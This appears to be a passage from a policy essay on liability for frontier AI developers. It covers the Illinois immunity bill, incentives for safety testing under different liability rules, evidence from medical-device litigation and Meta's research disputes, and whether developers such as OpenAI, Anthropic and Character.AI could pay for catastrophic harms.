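
The nuclear precedent is not very reassuring. Trout notes that the government used to set its fees for covering nuclear plants by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so operators paid no less if they ran their plants more safely. In his later work on insurance, he warns that a badly designed government backstop would create severe moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will pay for the losses.

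Taxpayers would still bear some risk if the government refused to set up a backstop. Trout argues that no government can credibly promise to abandon disaster victims or let a critical industry fail. A formal scheme at least lets the government set conditions in advance, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests requiring security measures, disclosure and contributions to the cost.

A cap is easiest to defend if it is far above the developer's own resources and the developer must insure up to it and pay for the risk above it. Without those conditions, Weil's criticism is right.

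### The Illinois immunity bill

Illinois considered a much more generous arrangement in 2026. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February. Under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Such harms had to involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage.

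The immunity covered a disaster of that size only if the harm came from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The hospital attacker planned and carried out the attack himself, so the families could probably still have sued. If an AI agent had attacked the hospitals on its own, the families could have recovered nothing from a developer that met the conditions and was not reckless.

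Strangely, the threshold would have let all the victims sue if an agent acting alone seriously injured 99 people, but none of them if it injured 100.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety plan, follow it before releasing a model, and publish a report on the model at release. The plan had to summarise the developer's tests, the results that would cause concern, its safeguards, its security and its use of outside assessors. But the bill did not say which tests to run or what result was good enough. Developers could redact trade secrets and security details. They could also skip both documents if they did not reasonably foresee that the new model would differ materially in capability or risk from one they had already evaluated.

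A developer with a similar safety plan could instead qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The agency's evaluation might have produced better information than a company's own summary, but the immunity did not depend on what the agency found.

OpenAI supported the bill. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said that such laws reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois have the technology (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI also said it wanted consistent rules across the states, with penalties similar to those in California and New York, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. The bill as introduced did not contain such penalties, and a developer that published nothing would only have lost its immunity.

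Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, that would have required independent audits and incident reports. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) also quotes two law professors who criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that intent is very hard to prove where AI is involved, and that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's state of mind. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it offered near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

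The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. Lawmakers chose the audit bill SB 315 instead.

### Immunity proposals in Congress

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a different exchange of immunity for disclosure. Her Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act dealt with mistakes in AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use. The professionals would remain responsible for their work, and developers would be protected from lawsuits if they published how their models were meant to work. The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits* reports that developers who acted recklessly would get no protection.

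Limiting AI developers' liability when professionals use their systems is easier to justify than giving developers immunity for catastrophes. A doctor can check an AI system's advice before acting on it, and the patient can still sue the doctor. If someone uses AI to attack a hospital, no professional checks the system's output before it harms patients, and an attacker with no money can't compensate them.

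Other Republicans want to expand developers' liability. In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft that would expose developers to both negligence and strict liability claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Congress had not passed a federal AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

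Blackburn's draft would also repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, treat that law as a warning against immunity for AI. They accept that many people credit it with making the modern internet possible, but blame it for letting platforms spread disinformation and harm children's mental health. It is still in force thirty years later, and American courts have only begun to find ways around it. If lawmakers grant immunity to a young industry, they may find it hard to withdraw once the industry has grown rich.

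### Whether liability delays useful products

The best argument for conditional immunity is that a company may abandon a useful product because it can't predict what courts will do, even if it would win most of the lawsuits. For example, a developer might refuse to supply medical companies, and patients would lose treatments that were worth the risk. Immunity removes that uncertainty, and it may also make a company more willing to publish its test results, because victims could no longer use them to win damages.

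*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) provides good evidence that liability risk can chill innovation. Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, while its total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars.

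DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

To measure the effect, Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because their failures could have reduced demand directly. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but implant patenting then fell by 36% relative to other devices. Companies of every size cut back, though the six largest cut back less. Foreign companies, which could buy from foreign suppliers more easily, also cut back less than American ones. This suggests that the loss of materials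 caused much of the decline.

In 1998, Congress exempted companies that only supplied materials, and implant patenting gradually recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo describe their analysis of the recovery as illustrative, so it is weaker evidence than the earlier fall in patenting. They estimate the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion or more a year, without subtracting any benefit from safer products.

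Liability could drive large AI suppliers out of some markets, since they may serve many small companies that would go bankrupt if sued. If a start-up's medical chatbot injured patients and the start-up couldn't pay, the patients might well sue the company whose model it ran on. That developer could then decide to stop serving medical customers.

But DuPont didn't design the implants and could do little to make them safer, whereas a frontier developer trains the model and chooses its safeguards. The 1998 law left implant makers liable for their own products, while SB 3444 would have protected the maker of the dangerous product. SB 3444 also applied only to disasters, so it would not have helped a developer worried about ordinary claims from medical patients. A liability cap in the billions would not have helped DuPont either, because its costs came from defending lawsuits that it won.

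Other research finds that liability does less to discourage innovation. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) cites two earlier studies in which greater liability risk was associated with more research spending or more patenting, partly because it rewards companies for inventing safer products. The paper's own study followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. A company facing mass litigation introduced about 40% fewer new products in the category concerned, typically for about seven years. The rate recovered after the litigation ended, the company's patenting did not fall, and its later products caused fewer and less serious injuries.

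The same study offers some support for immunity with demanding conditions. After the *Riegel* decision, there were fewer lawsuits over approved devices, which prevented the slowdown in new products that litigation causes. But those manufacturers needed a regulator's approval before they could sell their devices, while a developer in Illinois would only have had to follow its own safety plan.

None of these studies measures the effect of liability for catastrophes or of strict liability for AI. They make it plausible that developers would withdraw from some risky markets, particularly if their legal exposure were uncertain, but they don't show that society would be worse off as a result.

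### The value of one more safety test

A cap and an immunity affect a developer's decision to test very differently. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of causing $40 billion of harm. One more safety test, together with fixing what it finds, would cost $30 million and cut the chance to 0.3%. That would prevent $80 million of expected harm, a net gain to society of $50 million. The table uses these invented figures. Liability is strict in every row except the last, and the developer or its insurer can pay up to the cap.

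| Rule | Most the developer would pay | Expected damages saved by the test | Developer's gain after paying for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, able to pay everything | $40B | $80M | $50M |
| Full liability, able to pay only $10B | $10B | $20M | −$10M |
| Cap of $20B | $20B | $40M | $10M |
| Cap of $10B | $10B | $20M | −$10M |
| Immunity already secured | $0 | $0 | −$30M |

The developer would still run the test if its liability were capped above $15 billion, provided it could pay up to the cap. A $10 billion cap would have the same effect as having only $10 billion to lose.

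A high cap can still affect whether the developer releases the model at all. Suppose the release would earn $100 million before damages and the $30 million cost of the test, and the expected harm remaining after the test is $120 million. If the developer were fully liable and able to pay, it would expect to lose $50 million and would not release the model. With a $20 billion cap, it would expect to pay only $60 million in damages and earn $10 million, so it would release the model. The release would be good for society only if the model brought the public more than $50 million in benefits that the developer can't charge for.

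Immunity gives the developer a strong reason to run any test it needs to qualify. Without immunity, a strictly liable developer that could pay in full would expect $200 million in damages before the test, so it would spend $30 million to avoid them. Once it has qualified for immunity, another test saves it no money. Further testing could even expose it to liability again, because if it found a serious danger and released the model anyway, a court might call that reckless and remove its immunity.

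The value of conditional immunity therefore depends on its conditions. Under SB 3444, the developer would have written its own list of tests and had little financial reason to lengthen it. A legislature could instead require an independent evaluator to choose the tests and approve the results, but then someone outside the company would have to know which tests were needed.

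## Whether liability would make developers test

Supporters of strict liability as an alternative to required testing expect developers to test their models voluntarily. A developer that must pay for any harm its model causes can save money by finding dangers before release. But the test results could also help claimants in court, which may give the developer a reason not to test.

### What a test is worth to a developer

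Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and the developer releases it unchanged, it will cause $1 billion of harm. A fix that removes the danger costs $50 million, and a test that always shows whether the model is dangerous costs $5 million. The table compares what two strictly liable companies would expect to spend, including damages, given these invented figures. One company can pay for all the harm, and the other has only $60 million.

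| Developer | Releases without a test or fix | Fixes without testing | Tests, and fixes only if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able to pay in full | $100M | $50M | $10M |
| Has $60M | $6M | $50M | $10M |

Without a test, the richer company would apply the fix, because the $50 million cost is less than the $100 million it expects to pay in damages otherwise. With the test, it would need the fix only one time in ten, so its expected cost before paying for the test would fall to $5 million. It would therefore pay up to $45 million for the test.

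The poorer company can't lose more than $60 million, so releasing the model untested costs it only $6 million on average. It saves $4 million by not testing and exposes other people to $100 million of expected harm. In this example, a test is worth its price only to a company with more than $100 million to lose.

If the richer company's managers put the chance of danger at 0.4% instead of 10%, they would expect to pay $4 million in damages. They would therefore not spend $5 million on a test, even though testing is the obvious way to find out that their estimate is wrong.

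Test quality matters too. If the test missed half of all dangerous models, testing and fixing would cost the richer company $57.5 million on average, more than applying the fix to every model. Fixing every model would keep the public just as safe, but the company would need a fix that worked even when it didn't know what was wrong. A developer would find it hard to build safeguards against a hacking ability it had never measured.

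### Test results as evidence

If the developer in the hospital case had run a hacking test and got a bad result, the families could ask the court to make the developer hand over the report. *Operational Agency* (2026) says it is well established that claimants can use a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses to prove what the company knew. The paper also compares developers to tugboat owners, whom an American court expected to carry radios for weather warnings regardless of industry custom. It argues that a developer that has safety logs and risk assessments likewise has a duty to act on them.

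Liability may discourage testing, because a developer that never ran a test has no report to hand over in a lawsuit. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) warns that if liability requires recklessness or worse, companies may try to avoid it by not looking into what their models say or why. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds evidence of a related problem in cyber insurance. After a break-in, companies and their insurers sometimes find lawyers more useful than safety engineers, and hide an investigation's findings so that nobody can use them to prove negligence, which prevents other companies from learning from the attack.

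How much a developer gains from ignorance depends on the liability rule. Suppose the fix in the first example costs $150 million. A developer that knows only that its model has a 10% chance of being dangerous could reasonably decline to spend that much to prevent $100 million of expected harm. If the developer has tested the model and knows it is dangerous, declining would be unreasonable, because the fix would prevent $1 billion of harm. The company in this table can pay in full.

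| Rule | Developer's cost if it doesn't test | Developer's cost if it tests, and fixes if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100M | $20M |
| Negligence, where the court asks whether the developer should have tested | $100M | $20M |
| Negligence, where the court asks only whether it acted reasonably on what it knew | $0 | $20M |

In the last row, the developer saves $20 million by staying ignorant, and the public bears $100 million of expected harm.

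This fits Shavell's result in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) for companies that are indifferent to risk and can pay for the harm they cause. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarise it in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), strict liability leads these companies to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts judge the decision to become informed or only the care that followed. Kaplow and Shavell (1992) argue that negligence can lead people to gather too much information, because anyone who meets the standard of care escapes liability entirely.

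American product law is closer to the middle row. According to *Operational Agency*, the law treats sellers as knowing what reasonable testing would have revealed, and courts have held manufacturers responsible for knowing what an expert would know. But the families would still have to show what a reasonable test would have found. That may be easier for an AI model than for most products, because an expert could run the missing test on a saved copy if the developer had kept one and the court ordered access to it.

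### Punitive damages and imperfect fixes

Punitive damages can give a developer a reason not to find out whether its model is dangerous, even when it is strictly liable for compensation. Suppose the $50 million fix from the earlier example still leaves a dangerous model with a one in five chance of causing the $1 billion of harm. If the developer owed only compensation, it would test, because its average cost would be $30 million with testing and $70 million if it applied the fix to every model without testing.

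Now suppose a jury would add punitive damages of three times the compensation if the developer had known about the danger. Testing would then cost $90 million on average, while fixing without testing would still cost $70 million. The developer would cancel the test, although it would have saved society $40 million. Any punitive award above twice the compensation would have this effect, and American courts often allow higher ratios.

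The example probably exaggerates how often juries would punish a developer that had found a problem and spent $50 million on it, since the spending would be good evidence against recklessness. A developer has the most to fear if it finds a danger it can only partly remove and wants to release the model anyway. Removing the danger completely would prevent the attack, so there would be no lawsuit in which to use the report.

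Weil's scheme for near misses would remove much of the advantage of ignorance, because a developer would owe punitive damages whether or not it knew about the danger. But the jury would still have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. If the developer's own staff had written down an estimate of 2%, the claimants' lawyers would show it to the jury, while a developer with no estimate could hire an expert to argue for 0.02%. Developers would therefore still have some reason to avoid putting numbers on the worst risks.

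Ordinary compensation under strict liability does not depend on what the developer knew, but test results could still hurt the developer in court. The hospital families would have to persuade a judge that releasing the model was an abnormally dangerous activity, which requires a highly significant risk. A report showing that the model could break into most practice networks would help them. If the developer argued that the attacker could have carried out the attack with ordinary software, the report would also help the families prove that the model made it possible.

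Insurance can discourage people from investigating their risk under either rule. Bajtelsmit and Thistle study people who dislike risk and can buy full insurance at a fair price. An uninformed person pays a premium based on the average risk. Someone who investigates may learn that the risk is low and pay less, or learn that it is high and pay much more for premiums and precautions.

For example, suppose the fix worked perfectly but cost $900 million. A developer that didn't test its model could insure against the harm for $100 million. If it tested first, it would have a 90% chance of paying only $5 million for the test and a 10% chance of paying $905 million for the test and the fix. Testing is $5 million cheaper on average, but a cautious company might prefer the certain $100 million premium. An insurer could persuade it to test by refusing to cover untested models. Policies also usually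 run for a year, so a company with a bad record pays more when it renews. Bajtelsmit and Thistle accept that insurance therefore leaves some incentive to be careful.

### How compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

A law that makes developers publish their test results can discourage them from testing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study firms whose products may injure their own customers. Each firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers take silence as only a moderately bad sign, because some silent firms have never tested.

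Suppose a test costs $5 million. It has a 90% chance of a good result, which would raise the firm's profit by $8 million if customers heard about it, and a 10% chance of a bad result, which would lower profit by $40 million if they heard. If the firm can hide a bad result, it gains $7.2 million on average before paying for the test, so it runs the test. If it has to publish either result, the average gain falls to $3.2 million, which is less than the test costs, so it doesn't. These figures are invented and leave out what customers infer from silence, but they show why Polinsky and Shavell find that firms learn less when disclosure is compulsory.

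Either compulsory or voluntary disclosure may be better for society. Compulsory disclosure lets customers learn of bad test results as well as good ones, but firms test more when disclosure is voluntary, which gives customers more good results to act on. The same is true under negligence, because careful firms owe nothing and customers bear the remaining harm. Under strict liability, customers are fully compensated and don't mind how dangerous the product is, so compulsory disclosure doesn't change how much firms test.

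The patients in the hospital case were not customers, and most companies that buy an AI model probably care less about attacks on hospitals than about how well the model works. A bad test result would hurt the developer mainly through regulators, lawsuits and its reputation. Even under strict liability, disclosure could hurt a developer that might otherwise avoid a lawsuit, because victims could use the published result to work out whom to sue. Disclosure could also hurt a developer that couldn't pay full damages, since officials might stop a release that was profitable only because other people carried most of the risk.

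A legislature can avoid the problem by requiring tests as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell say compulsory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly control what firms investigate, but officials rarely know enough to do that. American rules make bicycle manufacturers test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic. An AI developer could likewise run every required hacking test and leave some other danger unexamined.

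The rejected Illinois immunity bill would have let developers choose which tests they had to report on, so a developer could have avoided bad results by leaving out the tests most likely to produce them.

### Meta's research on children

In September 2025, six current and former researchers at Meta, which develops AI models, alleged that its lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed studies of child safety in its virtual reality products. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports their claim that the legal team wanted to "establish plausible deniability" about harm to young users.

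Ten senators from both parties set out the allegations in a U.S. Senate (2025) letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. According to documents the whistleblowers gave them, a "Social Issues Protocol" required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying. Researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image. The whistleblowers also said Meta decided to open its headsets to children aged 10 to 13 before doing any meaningful research on the dangers, beyond whether the headset was physically safe to wear.

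Meta's legal staff reportedly blocked studies, citing "regulatory concerns" and reputation, and the company allegedly wanted to avoid *actual knowledge* that children were using the platform. The main US law on children's online privacy applies to a general-audience service once it has actual knowledge that it is collecting data from a child under 13. A company covered by such a rule can reduce its duties by not finding out its users' ages. Some of the research that did go ahead had awkward results for Meta. According to one internal document, 57.5% of teenagers lied about their age on its headset.

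A later ruling, on 23 October 2025, concerned a separate set of documents on teenagers' mental health (Field 2025, *DC Judge Won't Let Meta Claw Back Discovery Docs*). Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their work, and had done so specifically to limit the company's liability (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*). Lawyers' conversations with clients are normally confidential, but Williams applied an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud.

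Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, joined a brief asking the District's Court of Appeals to reverse the ruling. The court refused in July 2026, but held only that the ruling was not a clear and indisputable error, according to the Chamber's *Case Updates* (2026).

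Federal judges in related lawsuits have been more protective of Meta's lawyers. In January 2026, a judge in California said that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain documents about research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In June, a magistrate judge ruled that an employee's exchanges with lawyers who wanted changes to a slide deck were confidential, but ordered Meta to hand over more versions of the deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). In August, however, another judge refused to let Meta use confidentiality to broadly block a former researcher from testifying that its lawyers had interfered with his work, though she questioned whether the work was relevant (Daily Journal, *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*, 2026).

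The Washington ruling is good evidence that fear of liability can change what a company's researchers write down, but weaker evidence of how much research companies abandon. The accusations about virtual reality are still unproven. Meta's lawyers also worried about regulation and publicity, which would concern them even if nobody could sue. And the rulings concern accusations that Meta misled the public and acted carelessly, which depend heavily on what it knew. They are little evidence of how it would behave if it had to pay for harm regardless of what it knew.

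Evidence that liability makes companies test more is less direct. In Galasso and Luo's study of medical devices, companies that had been through mass litigation later sold products that caused fewer and less serious injuries. More testing could explain that, but so could better designs or avoiding risky products.

Frontier developers already run dangerous capability tests and publish many of the results, even though American claimants could use those results to prove negligence. The current level of liability has evidently not stopped them. But reputation, European law and the wish to shape future regulation also give them reasons to test, and outsiders cannot count the tests they decided not to run. Developers may also become more guarded as lawsuits multiply. AFP reports that Meta began using lawyers to screen sensitive research after facing scrutiny from Congress in 2021.

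The senators also asked Meta for all its research on how its AI tools might harm children and teenagers. Their letter cites a December 2023 survey in which parents wanted more controls on generative AI because they worried about inappropriate content.

### Protecting the results of safety tests

A legislature could encourage testing by barring claimants from using a developer's safety tests against it. American law has similar protections in other fields. Under the federal rules of evidence, claimants can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent or its product defective, partly because companies might otherwise delay repairs. A 2005 law lets hospitals share analyses of medical errors with patient safety organisations, and generally keeps those analyses out of court while leaving patients' ordinary medical records available.

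In the example with punitive damages, this protection would bring the expected cost of testing back down from $90 million to $30 million, and the developer would test. But under negligence, the hospital families might lose the best evidence of what the developer knew. Under strict liability they would lose less, because they wouldn't need to prove that the developer was careless. However, strict liability without punitive damages also gives developers less reason to avoid testing, so they would have less need for the protection.

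A narrower rule could protect only developers that promptly reported the test result to officials and dealt with the danger before release. It would not protect a company that found its model could attack hospitals, told nobody and released it unchanged. But courts would have to decide whether a developer had done enough about the danger, which would bring back some of the uncertainty the protection was meant to remove.

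Developers can already try to keep results confidential by running tests through their lawyers. That protects their requests for legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a claimant could still ask what the model did in a test. Testing this way also gives a company a reason to restrict who reads the results, even though the engineers who build the safeguards need them.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends letting companies report incidents voluntarily and anonymously to a government database, which would publish general trends and advice for the industry. This would let other companies learn from incidents without showing claimants whom to sue. But anonymity may not protect frontier developers, since there are so few of them that a detailed description could identify the company. The paper also recommends that the law make clear who is liable, but it warns against giving companies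 blanket immunity in return for certification.

Dana's *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* discusses similar measures for nanotechnology, another field where manufacturers knew little about the risks of new products. This "precautionary-study approach" combines compulsory testing and monitoring, public funding and voluntary testing.

### A presumption against developers that did not test

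Courts could also increase the liability of developers that don't test. If a developer had not run a reasonable test, the court would presume that the test would have revealed the danger and that a careful company would have acted on it. In the last row of the earlier table, this would raise the cost of not testing from $0 to $100 million, so the developer would choose to test.

The presumption would matter less under strict liability, where the developer already owes compensation, but it could apply to punitive damages. Some courts already treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court did so in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a patent case, where the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that thought its model had a 10% chance of being dangerous would probably not meet the high-probability requirement, but a legislature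 could set a lower threshold for catastrophic harms.

Under such a presumption, a developer might run a cheap test it expected the model to pass. The hospital families would argue that the test was too easy, and the court would have to decide what counted as a reasonable hacking test when the model was released. Developers would learn the answer only after someone had been hurt and a court had ruled, whereas a testing law could specify the test beforehand.

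## Whether developers could pay

A company can't lose more than it has, so damages beyond its assets don't add to the deterrent. A company that couldn't pay the full award is judgment-proof, even if it has billions of dollars. Shavell (1986) worked out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this affects a company's decisions about safety.

In one model of liability and regulation, a strictly liable company weighs the cost of taking care against the harm it could cause or the assets it could lose, whichever is smaller. If its assets are smaller than the harm, it takes less care the fewer assets it has, and a company with almost no assets takes none.

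### When a $1 billion safety measure is worth buying

In a hypothetical example, a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A $1 billion safety measure would cut that chance to 0.5%, preventing $5 billion of expected harm. But a strictly liable company with only $50 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss by just $250 million (0.5% of $50 billion), so it would not buy the measure. The measure would save the company more than it costs only if the company had more than $200 billion to lose.

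| What the company has to lose | Expected damages saved under strict liability | Expected damages saved under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50B | $0.25B | $0.5B |
| $150B | $0.75B | $1.5B |
| $250B | $1.25B | $2.5B |
| $1T or more | $5B | $10B |

The last column assumes that courts would treat the measure as reasonable care. A company that took it would then owe nothing after an accident, so it would save all of its expected damages rather than half. Under negligence, the measure is worth buying for any company with more than $100 billion to lose. Shavell proves more generally that companies begin to take proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability.

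This result is awkward for supporters of strict liability, because the $150 billion company in the table buys the measure only under negligence. But the result holds only if the court knows about the measure and requires it. A negligence court probably wouldn't require new research of the kind Weil wants to encourage, so the company would save nothing by paying for it.

Limited assets also affect whether a company releases a model. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses. The $50 billion AI company would decline the safety measure and expect to lose $500 million in damages. It would release the model if it expected to make more than $500 million from it, even though the expected harm to the public is $10 billion. A negligence rule doesn't solve this problem, because a company that has taken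 reasonable care can ignore the remaining risk.

### What the largest developers have to lose

OpenAI's value rose from $852 billion in March 2026 to $1.25 trillion in November, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. At either valuation, the company could lose far more than $200 billion, so it would buy the safety measure in the example.

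OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation reflects the profits that investors expect it to make, not money it has in the bank. Much of that value could vanish after a catastrophe as customers left and governments intervened. If a disaster reduced the company's value to $100 billion, its victims could collect roughly $100 billion at most. But if they collected it all, the owners would have lost the whole $1.25 trillion, and the prospect of that loss could give them a reason to prevent harm that the company could never pay for.

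This argument supports strict liability less than it seems to. In the example, the owners would lose $1.15 trillion even if nobody sued, and liability would take only the remaining $100 billion. Halving a 1% chance of that disaster would save them, on average, $5.75 billion in lost business and $500 million in damages, so they would buy the $1 billion measure even without a liability rule.

Liability matters more if customers would keep buying after the disaster. A bank that uses a model to write software might not cancel its contract because a criminal used the same model to attack a hospital. The developer would lose little business, so damages might be the main cost it faced.

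A developer's shares could also fall because of another developer's mistake. Anthropic warns investors that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That gives Anthropic a reason to care about its competitors' safety, but its own precautions protect only part of its value.

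High valuations can also fall quickly. OpenAI wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but scaled back its plans during a fall in AI shares. In the third quarter it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and is not close to failure, but while it loses this much, its value depends on investors' willingness to keep funding it.

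If a developer's value did collapse, its owners might become reckless in the way Ramakrishnan describes. Suppose a company whose shares have fallen to $2 billion can release an untested model with a 50% chance of earning $20 billion and a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The owners expect to gain $10 billion and lose only $200 million, because they have just $2 billion left to lose. The public's expected loss is $20 billion. The same company would have refused the gamble when it was worth $1.25 trillion, because it could have paid the full $200 billion and would have expected to lose $20 billion in damages. A liability rule therefore deters a developer least when financial trouble tempts it to cut corners.

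### Anthropic's cash and its prospectus

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club* puts its value at the end of that day at about $1.75 trillion. Its public filings are a better guide than its valuation to what it could pay. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is more than sixty times the $2 billion owed to the hospital families.

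Anthropic could not pay $1 trillion, and the families of people killed in a larger disaster might not get all of its cash. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that it can't cancel most of its cloud computing contracts. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers would claim what it owed them alongside the victims. Lenders with a legal claim on particular assets would usually be paid first.

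Anthropic told investors in its IPO prospectus that people could sue it over harm from its models and that it may not be able to insure itself adequately, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It warned that a catastrophe may exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Its existing cover may also fall short if third parties misuse a model, as in the hospital case, or if a model causes harm by itself. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning that this could leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses".

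Companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The filing also describes financial obligations that Anthropic already has. It agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. After a disaster, the holders of those indemnities could compete with the victims for the same money.

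### A million deaths

US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. That is eight times OpenAI's November valuation and almost twice the value of Apple, which Gulf News puts at $5.1 trillion. No company could pay that much, even if it sold everything it owned at its value the day before the disaster.

A very rich developer would still take some care to avoid a $10 trillion disaster. A measure that cut the chance of one from 1% to 0.5% would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. It would save OpenAI at most 0.5% of the $1.25 trillion the company could lose, or $6.25 billion, so OpenAI would buy the measure for $5 billion but not for $10 billion. The gap between OpenAI's interests and the public's widens as the disaster gets larger, because the company's possible loss stays the same. Weil proposes punitive damages for near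 misses to close that gap.

### How companies can arrange to have less to lose

A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. It might borrow heavily against its assets and pay the money out to shareholders, so that after an accident the lenders take what is left. Or it might put a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets, since a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's debts.

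In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins compared American industries and found that small companies had become more common where workers faced hazards that take years to cause disease. Large companies seemed to be leaving the dangerous work to small ones, which would have little money to pay damages when the lawsuits arrived.

A frontier developer would find it harder to hand training to a tiny company, which couldn't buy the computing power needed. It could more easily let a small company sell the finished model or run it for risky customers. But this wouldn't protect the developer if the law let victims sue the company that trained the model as well as the one that deployed it. Weil's proposal would let them, since it treats training frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity.

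### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character.AI, the company sued in *Garcia*, runs chatbots that play fictional characters. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026). At $10 million per death, even $100 million in assets would cover damages for only ten deaths.

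Character.AI had faced several lawsuits alleging that its chatbots led teenagers to harm themselves. TheWrap's *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets* (2026) reports that the company had settled some of them before its bankruptcy. Google was a co-defendant in *Garcia* and joined the settlement, so that family had a second, far richer defendant. Claimants who can sue only Character.AI are much worse off. An American bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company and gathers the claims in one court, where people with unproven injury claims have to share what is left with its other creditors.

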